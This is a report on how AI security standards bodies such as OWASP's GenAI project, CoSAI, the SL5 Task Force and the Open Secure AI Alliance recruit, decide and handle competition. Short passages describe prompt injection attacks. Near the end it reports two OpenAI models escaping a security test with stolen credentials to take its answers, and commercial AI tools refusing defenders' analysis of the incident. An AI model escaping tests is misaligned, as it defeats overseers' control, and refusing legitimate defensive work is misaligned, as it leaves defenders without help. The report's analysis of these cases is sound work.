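The work on agents attracts the most attention. The four workstreams have 91 forks between them, but the number of contributors may differ, because one person may fork several repositories, some people fork a repository and never change it, and regular editors may not need a fork at all. Much of the work may also happen in meetings, for which CoSAI publishes a calendar. Accepted changes per person would be a better measure, and the number of people who made more than one change would be the best.

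### Recruitment by invitation

The SL5 Task Force, which is writing a standard to protect frontier AI from nation states, recruits in the opposite way. In May 2025, two months after it was founded, its co-leader told a conference that they were "quietly running" a group of around forty people (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*). The task force later reported about fifty people across its two tracks. By March 2026 the technical track alone had 100 people, according to the standard's first public draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026).

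Executives in one track set the direction and pointed out obstacles. Technical experts in the other wrote and tested the requirements, working in five groups that covered machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

Selecting contributors gave the task force expertise that an open call might have missed. The draft would isolate a laboratory's most sensitive network from the outside world and send traffic between the laboratory's sites through two encryption devices from different suppliers. It also borrows from the construction rules for rooms where the US government handles classified information. Few volunteers have run such a facility. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency.

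Confidentiality matters just as much, because a security chief is unlikely to describe the weaknesses in a laboratory's defences on a public Slack channel. In her talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between the second and third of the five security levels, and added that nobody had stated this publicly. A group needs frank conversations with the laboratories to make a good estimate like this.

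Recruiting by invitation makes the work less open. Outsiders can identify only 25 of the people involved: the six authors and 19 others who asked to be acknowledged, in a list that was still incomplete in March. They also can't see who objected to what. Selection may filter out disagreement too, since the task force describes some of its technical members as "mission-aligned specialists". It may never invite an engineer who thinks the whole plan costs too much.

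The task force tries to make up for this by inviting comments on the draft. It lists the questions it couldn't settle, such as whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and asks laboratories, agencies, data centre operators and researchers for evidence. This gives critics a real chance to influence the draft, but only after the authors have chosen its basic structure. This approach would be harder to justify for a list of risks meant for every company that uses a chatbot, because its authors need to hear from many kinds of user and have fewer secrets to protect.

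The task force also trains newcomers through MATS, a research training programme, where three of its staff mentor researchers on subjects that include security engineering (MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*). Mentoring lets an invitation-only group find people outside its leaders' existing contacts and see their work before trusting them with anything sensitive.

### AI-assisted contributions

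The effort of writing used to discourage careless contributors to open standards bodies. Someone who spent a weekend on ten pages usually cared about the subject. An AI model can now produce ten pages in a minute or two, but a reviewer still has to check every claim in them.

The OWASP AI Exchange allows contributors to use AI, but anyone who submits work made with "material" help from it must disclose what they used it for and how much. For example, they might disclose that AI wrote the first draft and a person then rewrote most of it. The rule applies to work submitted to OWASP generally. Reviewers get a warning but still have just as much to read, and the rule relies on contributors to be honest and to judge for themselves what counts as "material".

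Most of the 2026 evidence on reviewers comes from the IETF. In February, Snijders (2026) complained in *Re: AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups* that several groups were receiving AI-generated drafts and then AI-generated reviews of those drafts from other senders. He objected mainly that such text takes little effort to send but a lot to read. In July, Nottingham described groups as "flooded" with AI-generated drafts in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* and noted that some AI-assisted messages came from partly or fully autonomous systems.

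Web standards groups have had similar trouble. Kolarik (2026) told a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that AI-generated replies seemed to be flooding its mailing list. Kolarik quoted an earlier message in which Manu Sporny said he had decided not to spend time on messages that might be an AI model's opinion unless they threatened the group's work. This is worrying for anyone who recruits volunteers, because an honest newcomer whose writing is overly polished may get no answer and leave.

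These complaints come from experienced participants, none of whom measured the hours that reviewers lost. AI authorship is also difficult to measure. In *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts*, Jiménez (2026) combined statistics on each draft's style with ratings from four AI models, but warned that each stylistic signal is weak alone and that technical documents are formal anyway.

AI assistance also brings in people the old system kept out. Chong Feng, who is not a native English speaker, takes part in several IETF groups and co-wrote *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026). Feng reads the original messages and decides on a position, then has an AI model draft it in English and checks that the draft says what Feng meant. The document began when a reader recognised AI-generated text and stopped replying to its sender. Farrell and Feng still disagree about whether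 it would be good if readers could no longer spot such text.

Rob Wilton, whom Snijders quoted, had an AI model write most of a set of draft guidelines. Wilton revised the draft, told reviewers where it came from and thought it was probably much better than his own first attempt would have been. The case against AI drafts is therefore weaker when a knowledgeable person has checked the text and is ready to answer questions about it.

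Standards bodies have been slow to agree on rules for using AI. In February, Levine (2026) told a participant that the IETF had no general guidelines on using language models. By August, Farrell and Feng were still urging it to write some. They tentatively advise forming a view before turning to AI, checking that the output matches it, and being open about the process. A separate draft circulating at the IETF proposes authorship guidelines that include disclosing AI use. The W3C Advisory Board's *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026) lets individuals decide whether to use AI and holds them responsible for the result. It recommends AI for tests, examples and editing, and warns that long automated arguments impose a "second-hand" burden on readers.

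The W3C board also warns that AI-generated text may infringe copyright, which matters more for a project that never asks contributors to sign anything. Bob Hinden (2026) favoured mandatory disclosure of AI use in drafts, but in an exchange with him, Levine predicted that the people with the worst AI-written drafts would lie. One participant in the later discussion thought declarations might become as common and as useless as cookie banners.

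Farrell and Feng point out that someone could hide instructions in a mailing list message to attack participants who read it with AI tools. This attack, called prompt injection, could affect a volunteer in an AI security group who asks an AI agent to summarise a month of discussion.

Open bodies may eventually borrow from the invitation model. Levine reported that some sections of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, received so many poor AI-written manuscripts that they accepted work only from people with a good record or a recommendation from someone who had one. A standards body could adopt a milder rule, letting anyone propose a short correction but requiring a few accepted corrections before someone can submit a whole chapter. The AI Exchange already does something similar, since anyone can suggest edits but people must apply to become authors. Such a rule would save reviewers'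 time, but it would also exclude the occasional expert who has a finished chapter but no record.

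## How does a volunteer group decide what a standard says?

Most volunteer groups accept a proposed change, such as a new paragraph on prompt injection, if nobody objects, and they vote only when somebody does. They can't vote on every paragraph, and they have no manager who can settle arguments. Groups differ a good deal in who gets to vote.

### Lazy consensus at the GenAI project

The OWASP GenAI Security Project makes decisions by lazy consensus, which means a proposal passes if nobody objects within a set time, here at least 72 hours. Any community member can make a proposal, either in a Slack message or by submitting the change itself. If someone objects, the group discusses the proposal and looks for general agreement. If that fails, the decision goes to the leader of the initiative, then to the core team that runs the project, and finally to the project's board.

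The project can adopt a proposal without a vote if nobody objects within 72 hours. For example, if a contributor proposes at noon on Monday to add a warning about shared passwords to a guide on AI agents, the warning goes in at noon on Thursday unless someone has objected. The project chose 72 hours to include people in every time zone, but a volunteer who works on OWASP only on Sundays would miss the whole discussion. Silence may mean that everyone agrees or that nobody read the message. The risk is small for a correction that someone can reverse the next week but larger for a decision that is hard to undo, so the project requires an explicit vote on anything that affects its strategic direction or legal standing.

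Only initiative leads, the core team and the board cast binding votes. If there are twenty of them, eleven must attend a meeting to meet the 51% quorum, and six of those eleven can pass a proposal. An electronic vote without a meeting needs a majority of all twenty, which is eleven. A proposal with six supporters could therefore pass at a meeting of eleven but fail in an electronic vote.

Anyone who wants to start an initiative writes a one- or two-page proposal setting out the goals, planned documents and schedule. The proposal must include a version that costs nothing, so the work doesn't depend on finding a sponsor, and must have enough committed contributors to meet the deadlines. The core team reviews the proposal, normally within four weeks, and may ask for changes. The core team and board then vote by simple majority over 72 hours. After approval, the leader reports on progress every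 two weeks. If the leader quits and nobody takes over, the board decides whether to close the initiative.

### Who elects the board?

The leader of an approved initiative joins the core team, which is the main way for an ordinary contributor to gain a binding vote. The board appoints the other core team members and can remove any of them by a two-thirds majority. The sitting board and core team elect board members to staggered two-year terms, and the board can change the rules on its own.

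This gives the board a lot of influence over its own re-election. For example, if a hypothetical board had seven members and had appointed six of a thirteen-person core team, the board and its appointees would have thirteen of the twenty votes, enough to win every election without the support of any initiative leader. The rules allow this, but there is no sign that the board has used its power this way.

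The best argument for this system is that it gives power to people who have done the work. It also makes a takeover harder. If everyone in the project's community of 30,000 could vote, a security vendor could ask a few hundred employees to join and elect its candidate. A record of useful contributions takes much longer to fake. A small group of experienced people can also decide quickly, which helps when new attacks appear every month.

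The argument against this system is that the people in charge decide who has earned a place among them, and people tend to see merit in those who agree with them. A contributor who thinks the board favours its sponsors can complain but can't vote the board out. The licence offers some protection because it lets dissatisfied contributors copy all the documents and continue elsewhere, but they couldn't use the OWASP name. The system seems reasonable for a young project that needs to publish quickly. It becomes harder to defend as companies write the project's lists into contracts, because the board's decisions then affect many people who have no say in them.

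The parent foundation is more democratic. Its members elect all seven directors of its Global Board for two-year terms, and the board's meetings are generally open to the public, according to OWASP's *Global Board*. A GenAI contributor who joins OWASP can therefore help choose the foundation's board but not the project's. OWASP also calls for "fair and open elections" when a project's leaders can't agree, but this doesn't help contributors who disagree with united leaders.

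### When the host foundation decides

An argument over "flagship" status in February 2025 showed that the Global Board also has authority that the projects and OWASP's committees lack. OWASP gives that status to a few projects it considers mature and important to its mission. Springett, vice chair of the Global Board, asked OWASP's Project Committee to review both AI projects and recommend them if they met the criteria. Scott Clinton, a leader of the GenAI project, offered to send an updated business review and mentioned five new sponsors in a month and more than a thousand downloads a day.

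The committee discussed the request the next day and declined to make a recommendation. Björn Kimminich reported its view that flagship status was "a board decision exclusively", because it could involve strategic or political factors that the committee knew too little about. Springett pointed out that, under its charter, the committee was supposed to evaluate these requests and advise the board. Springett argued that if the committee was right, someone should change the charter, and offered to take a motion straight to the board. A month later OWASP (2025) announced the GenAI project's promotion, and OWASP's director, Andrew van der Stock, said that a flagship needs a Global Board vote "after a thorough evaluation".

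The board would have made the final decision on either reading, because OWASP's *Community Policies* reserve strategy, policy and oversight for it, and the charter gave the committee only the right to advise. The committee gave up that right more than the board took it away, and it isn't clear who carried out the thorough evaluation instead.

The committee seems to have had more influence through informal advice. Clinton wrote that the project was changing its name and making the Top 10 one of several initiatives in response to the committee's earlier feedback. The board's decision raised the project's status but changed nothing in the Top 10 itself. A host foundation can fully control a project's name and rank and still leave the content to volunteers.

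### Two levels at CoSAI

CoSAI gives its paying sponsors a more direct say over content, because they hold nearly all the votes on its governing board. Below the board, a technical steering committee oversees the workstreams and chooses their leaders, who don't have to work for a sponsor. CoSAI uses lazy consensus for drafts, but asks anyone proposing a major change to allow at least seven working days for comments (CoSAI, 2024). That is at least nine calendar days, three times the GenAI project's minimum.

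Finishing a document requires more than lazy consensus. The workstream's leaders get its contributors to agree, then ask the steering committee and the governing board for a five-day review. A majority of all the committee's voting members, not just those present, must approve the document. The board then has three to five days to raise objections, or it can hold a vote. OASIS Open requires fourteen days' notice before the board starts to decide, so an official release takes at least seventeen days from that notice. A specification needs a larger majority of the board.

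Because absent members effectively count as votes against, a few busy people could block decisions. To prevent this, CoSAI suspends the vote of any committee member who misses two meetings in a row without giving notice or sending an alternate. If six of eighteen members stopped attending, a document would need votes from ten of the remaining twelve until the suspensions took effect, and from seven afterwards. Members get their votes back by attending two consecutive meetings.

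Each founding sponsor and each "premier" sponsor can appoint one committee member. The governing board chooses at least two members from outside the sponsors, with at most one for each workstream. CoSAI has four workstreams, so if all fourteen founding sponsors took their seats and the board filled every outside seat, outsiders would have four of the eighteen votes. The board unanimously decided to give OWASP the first outside seat, van der Veer told OWASP's directors in *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (2025). The AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance later joined the committee too.

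The committee must pick one of these outsiders as its representative on the governing board, so that no company gets two votes there. This is a sensible precaution, although the sponsors decide which outsiders are eligible. CoSAI lists employees of Google and Cisco as chairs of the board and employees of IBM and Anthropic as chairs of the committee. All four companies are founding sponsors.

The Linux Foundation usually has one body manage a project's money and another manage its technical work, so that companies can't gain technical influence by paying dues. CoSAI couldn't fully copy this arrangement because OASIS doesn't let a governing board delegate approval of releases. The sponsors' involvement helps because it is harder for a company to ignore advice that its own representative approved. But it also means that a paper critical of how most AI companies protect their models would need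 approval from people who work for those companies.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF does not count votes, so it does not have to decide who may vote. Its unofficial motto is "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means the dominant view of a working group, supported by well over half of the active participants, but there is no exact threshold. The group's chair decides whether the group has reached rough consensus.

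If the chair thinks the working group broadly agrees on a draft, the group gets a last chance to comment. A steering group of about twenty experienced participants then reviews the draft and asks the whole IETF for comments. Anyone who thinks the chair made a mistake can appeal, and the steering group can send the draft back to the working group.

This makes it less useful to pack a meeting, because the chair can ignore twenty people who repeat the same weak objection. It also suits an organisation without formal members, which would struggle to decide who could vote. But the outcome depends heavily on the chair's judgement, and engineers from leading companies are more likely to become chairs.

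The IETF's "running code" test is harder to apply to AI security. IETF participants can build two programs from a draft and see if they communicate, which often reveals mistakes they would miss in discussion. A list of risks can't be run, so the closest equivalent is probably a record of which attacks have happened. The GenAI project recently began to use one.

### Do commercial interests slow things down?

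People who write standards often complain that companies' interests delay agreement. The economist Timothy Simcoe tested this on IETF documents from 1993 to 2003, when the internet turned from a research network into a business. The estimates below come from *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012.

Simcoe measured each working group's commercial importance by its "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses. Commercially important technology may also be more complicated, so finding that groups with higher ratios were slower wouldn't have shown that commercial conflict caused the delay. Simcoe therefore compared official standards with documents that the same groups publish through the same process but that only provide information or describe experiments. Companies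 have much less reason to fight over these other documents, because the IETF doesn't endorse them. A commercial fight should therefore delay only the standards, while a slow chair or a difficult subject should delay both kinds.

On average, a standard took 774 days and an unendorsed document took 595. The main comparison covered 773 standards and 393 other documents. For each additional percentage point of commercial participation, standards took 7.8 days longer relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so a typical standard took roughly 234 extra days, or nearly eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group, but remained statistically significant.

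The main weakness of the study is that the IETF didn't assign documents to the two categories at random. Contributors might have given up on a controversial standard and published it as information instead. To deal with this, Simcoe predicted each document's intended category from its first draft, using words such as "must" and "should" in capitals, which mark formal requirements in IETF standards. The estimate rose to 12.3 days per point but became much less precise. The original figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

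Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer companies in exchange for agreement. But among standards from the same working group, the difference shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In Simcoe's mathematical model, each committee member sponsors a proposal, and the proposals improve over time, so waiting can lead to a better standard. The wait becomes too long only if members profit from having their own proposal win and can't easily compensate the losers. Standards that took longer later received more citations, but this may be because important standards attract both more citations and more arguments.

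AI security guidance resembles the documents that the IETF doesn't endorse, because nobody has to conform to it. This could help explain why lazy consensus works for the GenAI project. If large customers began to demand compliance with its documents, vendors would have more reason to object, and fewer 72-hour periods would pass without an objection. Nobody has measured this in AI security, and it would be rash to apply an estimate of 7.8 days per point to such different documents.

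### How the project ranked the 2026 Top 10

A ranking helps some companies and hurts others even if nobody has to follow it. A company that sells protection against prompt injection would like that risk to stay in first place, and compromise wording can't settle the dispute because only one risk can be first. The GenAI project decides the order by a vote among hundreds of practitioners, many more than can vote on how the project is run. For the edition published in August 2026, it combined this vote with records of real incidents.

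The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort each record by type of risk. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that this was the first time in three years there had been enough data to "really weigh into the decision making".

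The vote received three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. If both are scored from 0 to 1, the formula is:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

Two risks with invented scores show how much the weights matter.

| | Vote score | Incident score | Combined, 75% vote | Combined, 80% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.76 |
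| Risk B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Voters prefer A, but B wins at the project's 75% vote weight because it has caused many more incidents. A would win if the vote's weight rose above about 78%. At 75%, a risk that trails in the vote can overtake another only if its lead in incident score is more than three times its deficit in the vote. A risk more than a third of a point behind in the vote can't catch up, since the incident score can't exceed 1.

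The project has to choose the weights for the vote and incident scores, because incident data can't determine them. The incident scores also depend on how the project converts counts into numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose three risks have 3,000, 600 and 300 incidents. Dividing each count by the largest would give scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Scoring the risks by rank could give 1, 0.5 and 0, which would raise the middle risk's score considerably. If the project publishes the vote and incident scores separately, readers can try other weights.

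The final order appears in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
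| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency, unbounded consumption (running up huge computing bills) and misinformation rose in the ranking, while improper output handling (trusting a model's output without checking it) fell. The other six risks kept the same relative order, so Respan's comment that "almost everything moved" makes the change sound bigger than it was. The ranks alone can't show how much of the change came from the incidents, because practitioners may also have changed their minds since 2025.

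### Why the votes and the incidents disagreed

Practitioners again put prompt injection first, although the project found relatively few recorded cases, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. Invicti, which sells security testing, says in the title of its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the top risk "almost didn't make it". The formula makes this plausible, because a risk with a perfect vote score and no incidents would get 0.75, the same as Risk B.

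One likely reason is that prompt injection is a method of attack, while incident reports often describe the damage. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an AI assistant that reads it deletes a customer database. The attack began with prompt injection, but it succeeded because the assistant had permission to delete the database, an example of excessive agency. The company will notice the missing data but may never find the email. A classifier given the company's report could then reasonably file the case under excessive agency alone.

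This may have helped excessive agency rise from sixth to third, but the voters could have moved it up even without the data. Many more companies were using agents by 2026, so practitioners had more chances to see an agent do something it shouldn't have been able to do.

Incident records have other biases. Companies don't have to publish most attacks, and companies with good monitoring discover more of them. Vulnerability databases are best at recording flaws in particular products, especially flaws a vendor can fix, whereas prompt injection is a general weakness of language models. A database of AI harm probably depends heavily on what journalists and the public notice. A simple count also gives a brief embarrassment the same weight as a serious theft, and it can't include attacks nobody has tried yet. A risk may also have few incidents because companies heeded earlier warnings about it.

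Classification errors matter most for rare risks. If a category had 60 real cases and the classifiers wrongly added 1% of the other 6,579 records, its count would more than double.

Voters can consider severity and future threats, and they may know about attacks that their employers never disclosed. But they can also be influenced by an impressive conference demonstration, the products their companies sell, or last year's list. Prompt injection has an advantage because it is already well known as the number one risk. Voters are also people who chose to join an AI security project, and their concerns may differ from those of the hospital or bank that has to use the list.

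Since the two sources have different errors, a large disagreement between them is a good reason to investigate. The Top 10, as quoted by Invicti, says that the disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did". A combined score hides these disagreements, so a security team with limited time would benefit from checking the incidents behind a risk as well as its rank.

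## How can competing firms write a standard together?

Cisco and Palo Alto Networks compete for the same security budgets, yet in 2026 both joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA founded to build shared defences for AI. Competitors can gain from writing a standard together if it makes their market larger or cheaper to serve. Each would also like the standard to favour its own products, and competition law limits what they may discuss while writing it.

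### When rivals gain from cooperating

The simplest reason to cooperate is a shared threat. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counted at least five security projects and coalitions announced within two months. AI models had become so good at finding flaws in open-source software that the people who fix them couldn't keep up. Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Researchers using the same AI tools were also sending in duplicate reports of Linux flaws. Two rival banks that both run OpenSSL need the same repair, so it's wasteful for each to pay a team to write it. Members of Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, share one response team and one process for disclosing flaws.

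Compatibility also saves work. If ten companies make AI agents and twenty make tools to monitor them, connecting every agent to every tool takes 200 connectors. If they agree on one log format, each company writes a single connector, for a total of 30.

A standard can also make customers more willing to buy. A hospital that can't tell a good monitoring tool from a bad one may buy neither. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on these tools, and an agreed test would raise that to $150 million by making products easier to compare. If a vendor's share fell from 30% to 25%, its sales would still rise from $30 million to $37.5 million. But if new entrants cut the market leader's share from 70% to 45%, the leader's sales would fall from $70 million to $67.5 million. The leader might therefore prefer to have no agreed test, so that customers who can't compare products choose the best-known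 name.

Companies that share one layer of technology can still compete on the products they build around it. The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that when many organisations can adapt capable models, "rivalry extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". NVIDIA sells chips to nearly all of those model developers, so it benefits when there are more of them. This helps explain why a chipmaker gives away security software, though it doesn't make the argument for open models wrong.

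### How a company can bend the text

Suppose a draft says that operators must be able to stop an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. A company that sells network filters might propose that operators must "block the agent's network traffic" instead. The change looks like a helpful clarification, but it favors the company's product over a rival's that is built into the agent's software and doesn't block traffic. Reviewers can resist such changes by describing the result they want and leaving the method open. This works well for guidance, but a specification often has to name a method, because otherwise nobody can check whether a product conforms.

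A company whose product isn't ready may prefer to slow the work down. It can ask for another review, or raise a new objection each time the group answers the last one. Such delays may be part of the reason commercially important internet standards took longer in Simcoe's study. Lazy consensus makes delay easy, since one objection is enough to stop a proposal from passing automatically.

Other companies join mainly to watch. They learn early what customers may soon ask for, and they get their logo on the membership page. The alliance had over 120 member organisations when it published its first proposal, but the Linux Foundation named only five as drafters, along with unspecified "other members". Watching does little harm if the body doesn't present every member as a supporter of the text. It may even help, because a company that has followed the drafting can adopt the standard sooner.

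A firm can also gain influence less visibly, by paying staff to work on the standard. Two full-time engineers provide 80 hours a week, as much as twenty volunteers who each give four. The engineers can attend every meeting, answer every comment within a day and write the first draft that everyone else edits, so they can shape the text without extra votes. Their employer may only want to finish a useful document, but the document will still tend to reflect the employer's own problems.

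Some open-source projects limit the number of seats that one employer can hold. For example, no more than two members of the Python programming language's five-member steering council can work for the same company. Projects with such limits have to count affiliated companies as one employer. AI News' *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* lists both Google and the security company Wiz as founding sponsors of CoSAI, and Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025. Seat limits also don't control who writes the drafts. Publishing each employer's share of accepted changes would help, although OWASP, where people take part as individuals, would first have to ask contributors where they work.

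### Who owns the words and the methods?

CoSAI's signed licence agreement and OWASP's automatic grant suit different kinds of contribution. If a bank owns the three pages on prompt injection that its engineer wrote at work, it could later ask OWASP to remove them. CoSAI's agreement, which employers may also have to sign, makes someone more likely to check who owns the text before it is submitted. But the bank's lawyers may take weeks to approve the agreement, which is a long delay for three pages and an unreasonable one for a corrected typo. OWASP accepts a small legal risk in return for more contributors. That seems sensible for short passages of advice, because a bank would gain almost nothing by reclaiming them, but less so for a large tool or a complete specification that a company might regret giving away.

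Patents are a separate problem because they can cover the method a document describes, while copyright covers its words. The Creative Commons licences that OWASP and CoSAI use for documents explicitly exclude patents, as does the AI Exchange's waiver. A contributor could therefore describe a patented way to detect prompt injection, wait until hundreds of companies had adopted it and then demand royalties.

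In 1992 Dell's representative on a standards committee certified that a new design for connecting computer components didn't infringe any Dell patent. After the design became popular, Dell told other manufacturers that it infringed one. In 1996 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust authorities, barred Dell from enforcing the patent against them.

A non-assert covenant prevents most patent disputes over a specification. It is a promise not to enforce certain patents against people who implement the specification. CoSAI has one through OASIS, so a start-up that builds a CoSAI specification into a product is protected from patent lawsuits by the companies that helped write it. However, the covenant can't bind a company that never took part, and such promises usually cover only patents that an implementer can't avoid using. The covenant may also deter companies with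 large patent collections, since their lawyers must work out what they are giving up before an engineer can contribute.

The difference matters little for most of what the two groups publish, because there are many ways to follow advice such as "limit what the agent can do" and no single patent is likely to cover them all. It will matter more as OWASP publishes specifications such as its Agent Control Standard. Publishing any accompanying code under the Apache 2.0 licence would partly solve the problem, because each contributor would also license any of its patents that its contribution would infringe.

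### What may competitors talk about?

Competition law generally allows rivals to agree on technical standards, but two US Supreme Court cases show how they can get into trouble.

In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a National Fire Protection Association code that many US states and cities adopt as law. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote at the annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued. The association had decided that the steel companies circumvented its rules without breaking them, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from antitrust law. They were free to argue that plastic was dangerous,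 but not to pack the meeting with voters who shared their financial interest.

OWASP's rules for electing the GenAI project's board would make it difficult to pack that vote, but hundreds of people take part in the vote that ranks the Top 10. A vendor that asked two hundred employees to vote for the risk its product addresses could face much the same antitrust claim as Allied Tube did, though harm to its rivals would be harder to prove because few laws incorporate the list.

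In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) liable for a scheme its volunteers carried out, because they appeared to speak for the society. ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The society publishes safety rules for boilers, and McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A McDonnell & Miller executive who was vice-chair of the relevant ASME subcommittee helped draft a question to ASME that was really about a new device from a rival, Hydrolevel. The subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that suggested the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to put off Hydrolevel's customers.

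If the leader of an OWASP initiative tells a customer on Slack that a competitor's product "doesn't meet the Top 10", the customer may take that as OWASP's view. Any volunteer group with a respected name faces this risk, and can reduce it by having someone without a stake answer questions about particular products, or by refusing to answer them.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives US standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work against the harm to competition rather than condemn it automatically, and a body that notifies the authorities in advance faces ordinary damages instead of triple damages. But the act excludes agreements on prices and the division of markets, and its protection for standards bodies doesn't extend to participating companies. A body may also have to prove that it qualifies, as AMTSO's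 dispute with NSS Labs showed.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standards agreement normally raises no competition concerns if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and outsiders can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Open volunteer groups meet most of these conditions almost by default. The guidelines are stricter about what companies tell each other. A company that hears a rival's future prices at a meeting, even if it says nothing, may be presumed to have taken them into account unless it makes clear that it doesn't want the information.

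The table gives examples from AI security, although the details of a case can change the answer.

| Usually safe | Risky |
|---|---|
| How an attack works and which defences stopped it | What each company will charge for those defences |
| Which test a monitoring tool should pass | Which supplier everyone should stop using |
| Whether a proposed requirement is practical | When each company will release its next product |
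| Evidence that one design fails more often | Recruiting voters to defeat a rival's design |

AI developers might want to delay dangerous models together, but agreeing on release dates could raise antitrust problems. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason why developers don't cooperate more. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a group of six large AI developers, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs. They had not discussed how to counter it. US authorities added to the uncertainty in late 2024 when they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

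A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would protect companies that share information about certain severe AI risks, or that agree to delay a model because of them. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and they would have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to a delay. The article isn't a neutral source, because the people who wrote it had made an earlier proposal of their own and advised the bill's sponsors. AI developers also have other reasons to avoid helping each other, as the article acknowledges, and antitrust law gives them a respectable excuse. Antitrust law hasn't stopped Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA from sponsoring public guidance together at CoSAI.

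### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test. The models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take the test's answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI tools refused to analyse records of the attack, apparently because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's engineers instead examined more than 17,000 actions with GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, running on their own machines. NVIDIA's main argument that defenders need open models was based on this episode.

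NVIDIA's launch statement described a mission and listed partners but included no charter, board or voting rules. Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, wrote at the time that the project needed "one neutral home". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the group. Competitors had good reason to hesitate, because NVIDIA could have changed the alliance's purpose, chosen which tools to promote or closed the alliance down, and they would have had no rule to appeal to.

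Even without a charter, the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Joining was easy, since the launch statement didn't commit partners to any particular amount of work. NVIDIA calls all the companies on its list "inaugural partners", including Amazon and Visa, which SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* described as new members in August. The label is therefore weak evidence of who shaped the project.

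On 2 September NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which had been a partner from the start. As a neutral host, the foundation can hold a project's name, assets and rules so that no participating company controls them. Vaughan-Nichols expected this to make other companies more willing to contribute code and research. Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) linked the move to NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face. It said NVIDIA had announced the deal, worth about €11 billion, a few days earlier. If the deal goes through, two of the five companies that led the alliance's first proposal will have the same owner, so neutral rules will matter even more.

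It's less clear who makes decisions now. In September the alliance's website had a membership form and a public repository for proposals, but its home page listed no charter or governing board. The alliance may well adopt the Linux Foundation's usual practice of separating budget decisions from technical ones. Until it publishes its rules, members won't know how they could outvote NVIDIA.

### Who stayed outside, and why?

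OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined by August, and Meta is not on NVIDIA's list either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company stayed out because he worried about people using open-weight models as weapons, according to The Stack. He called instead for mandatory safety tests for all AI models.

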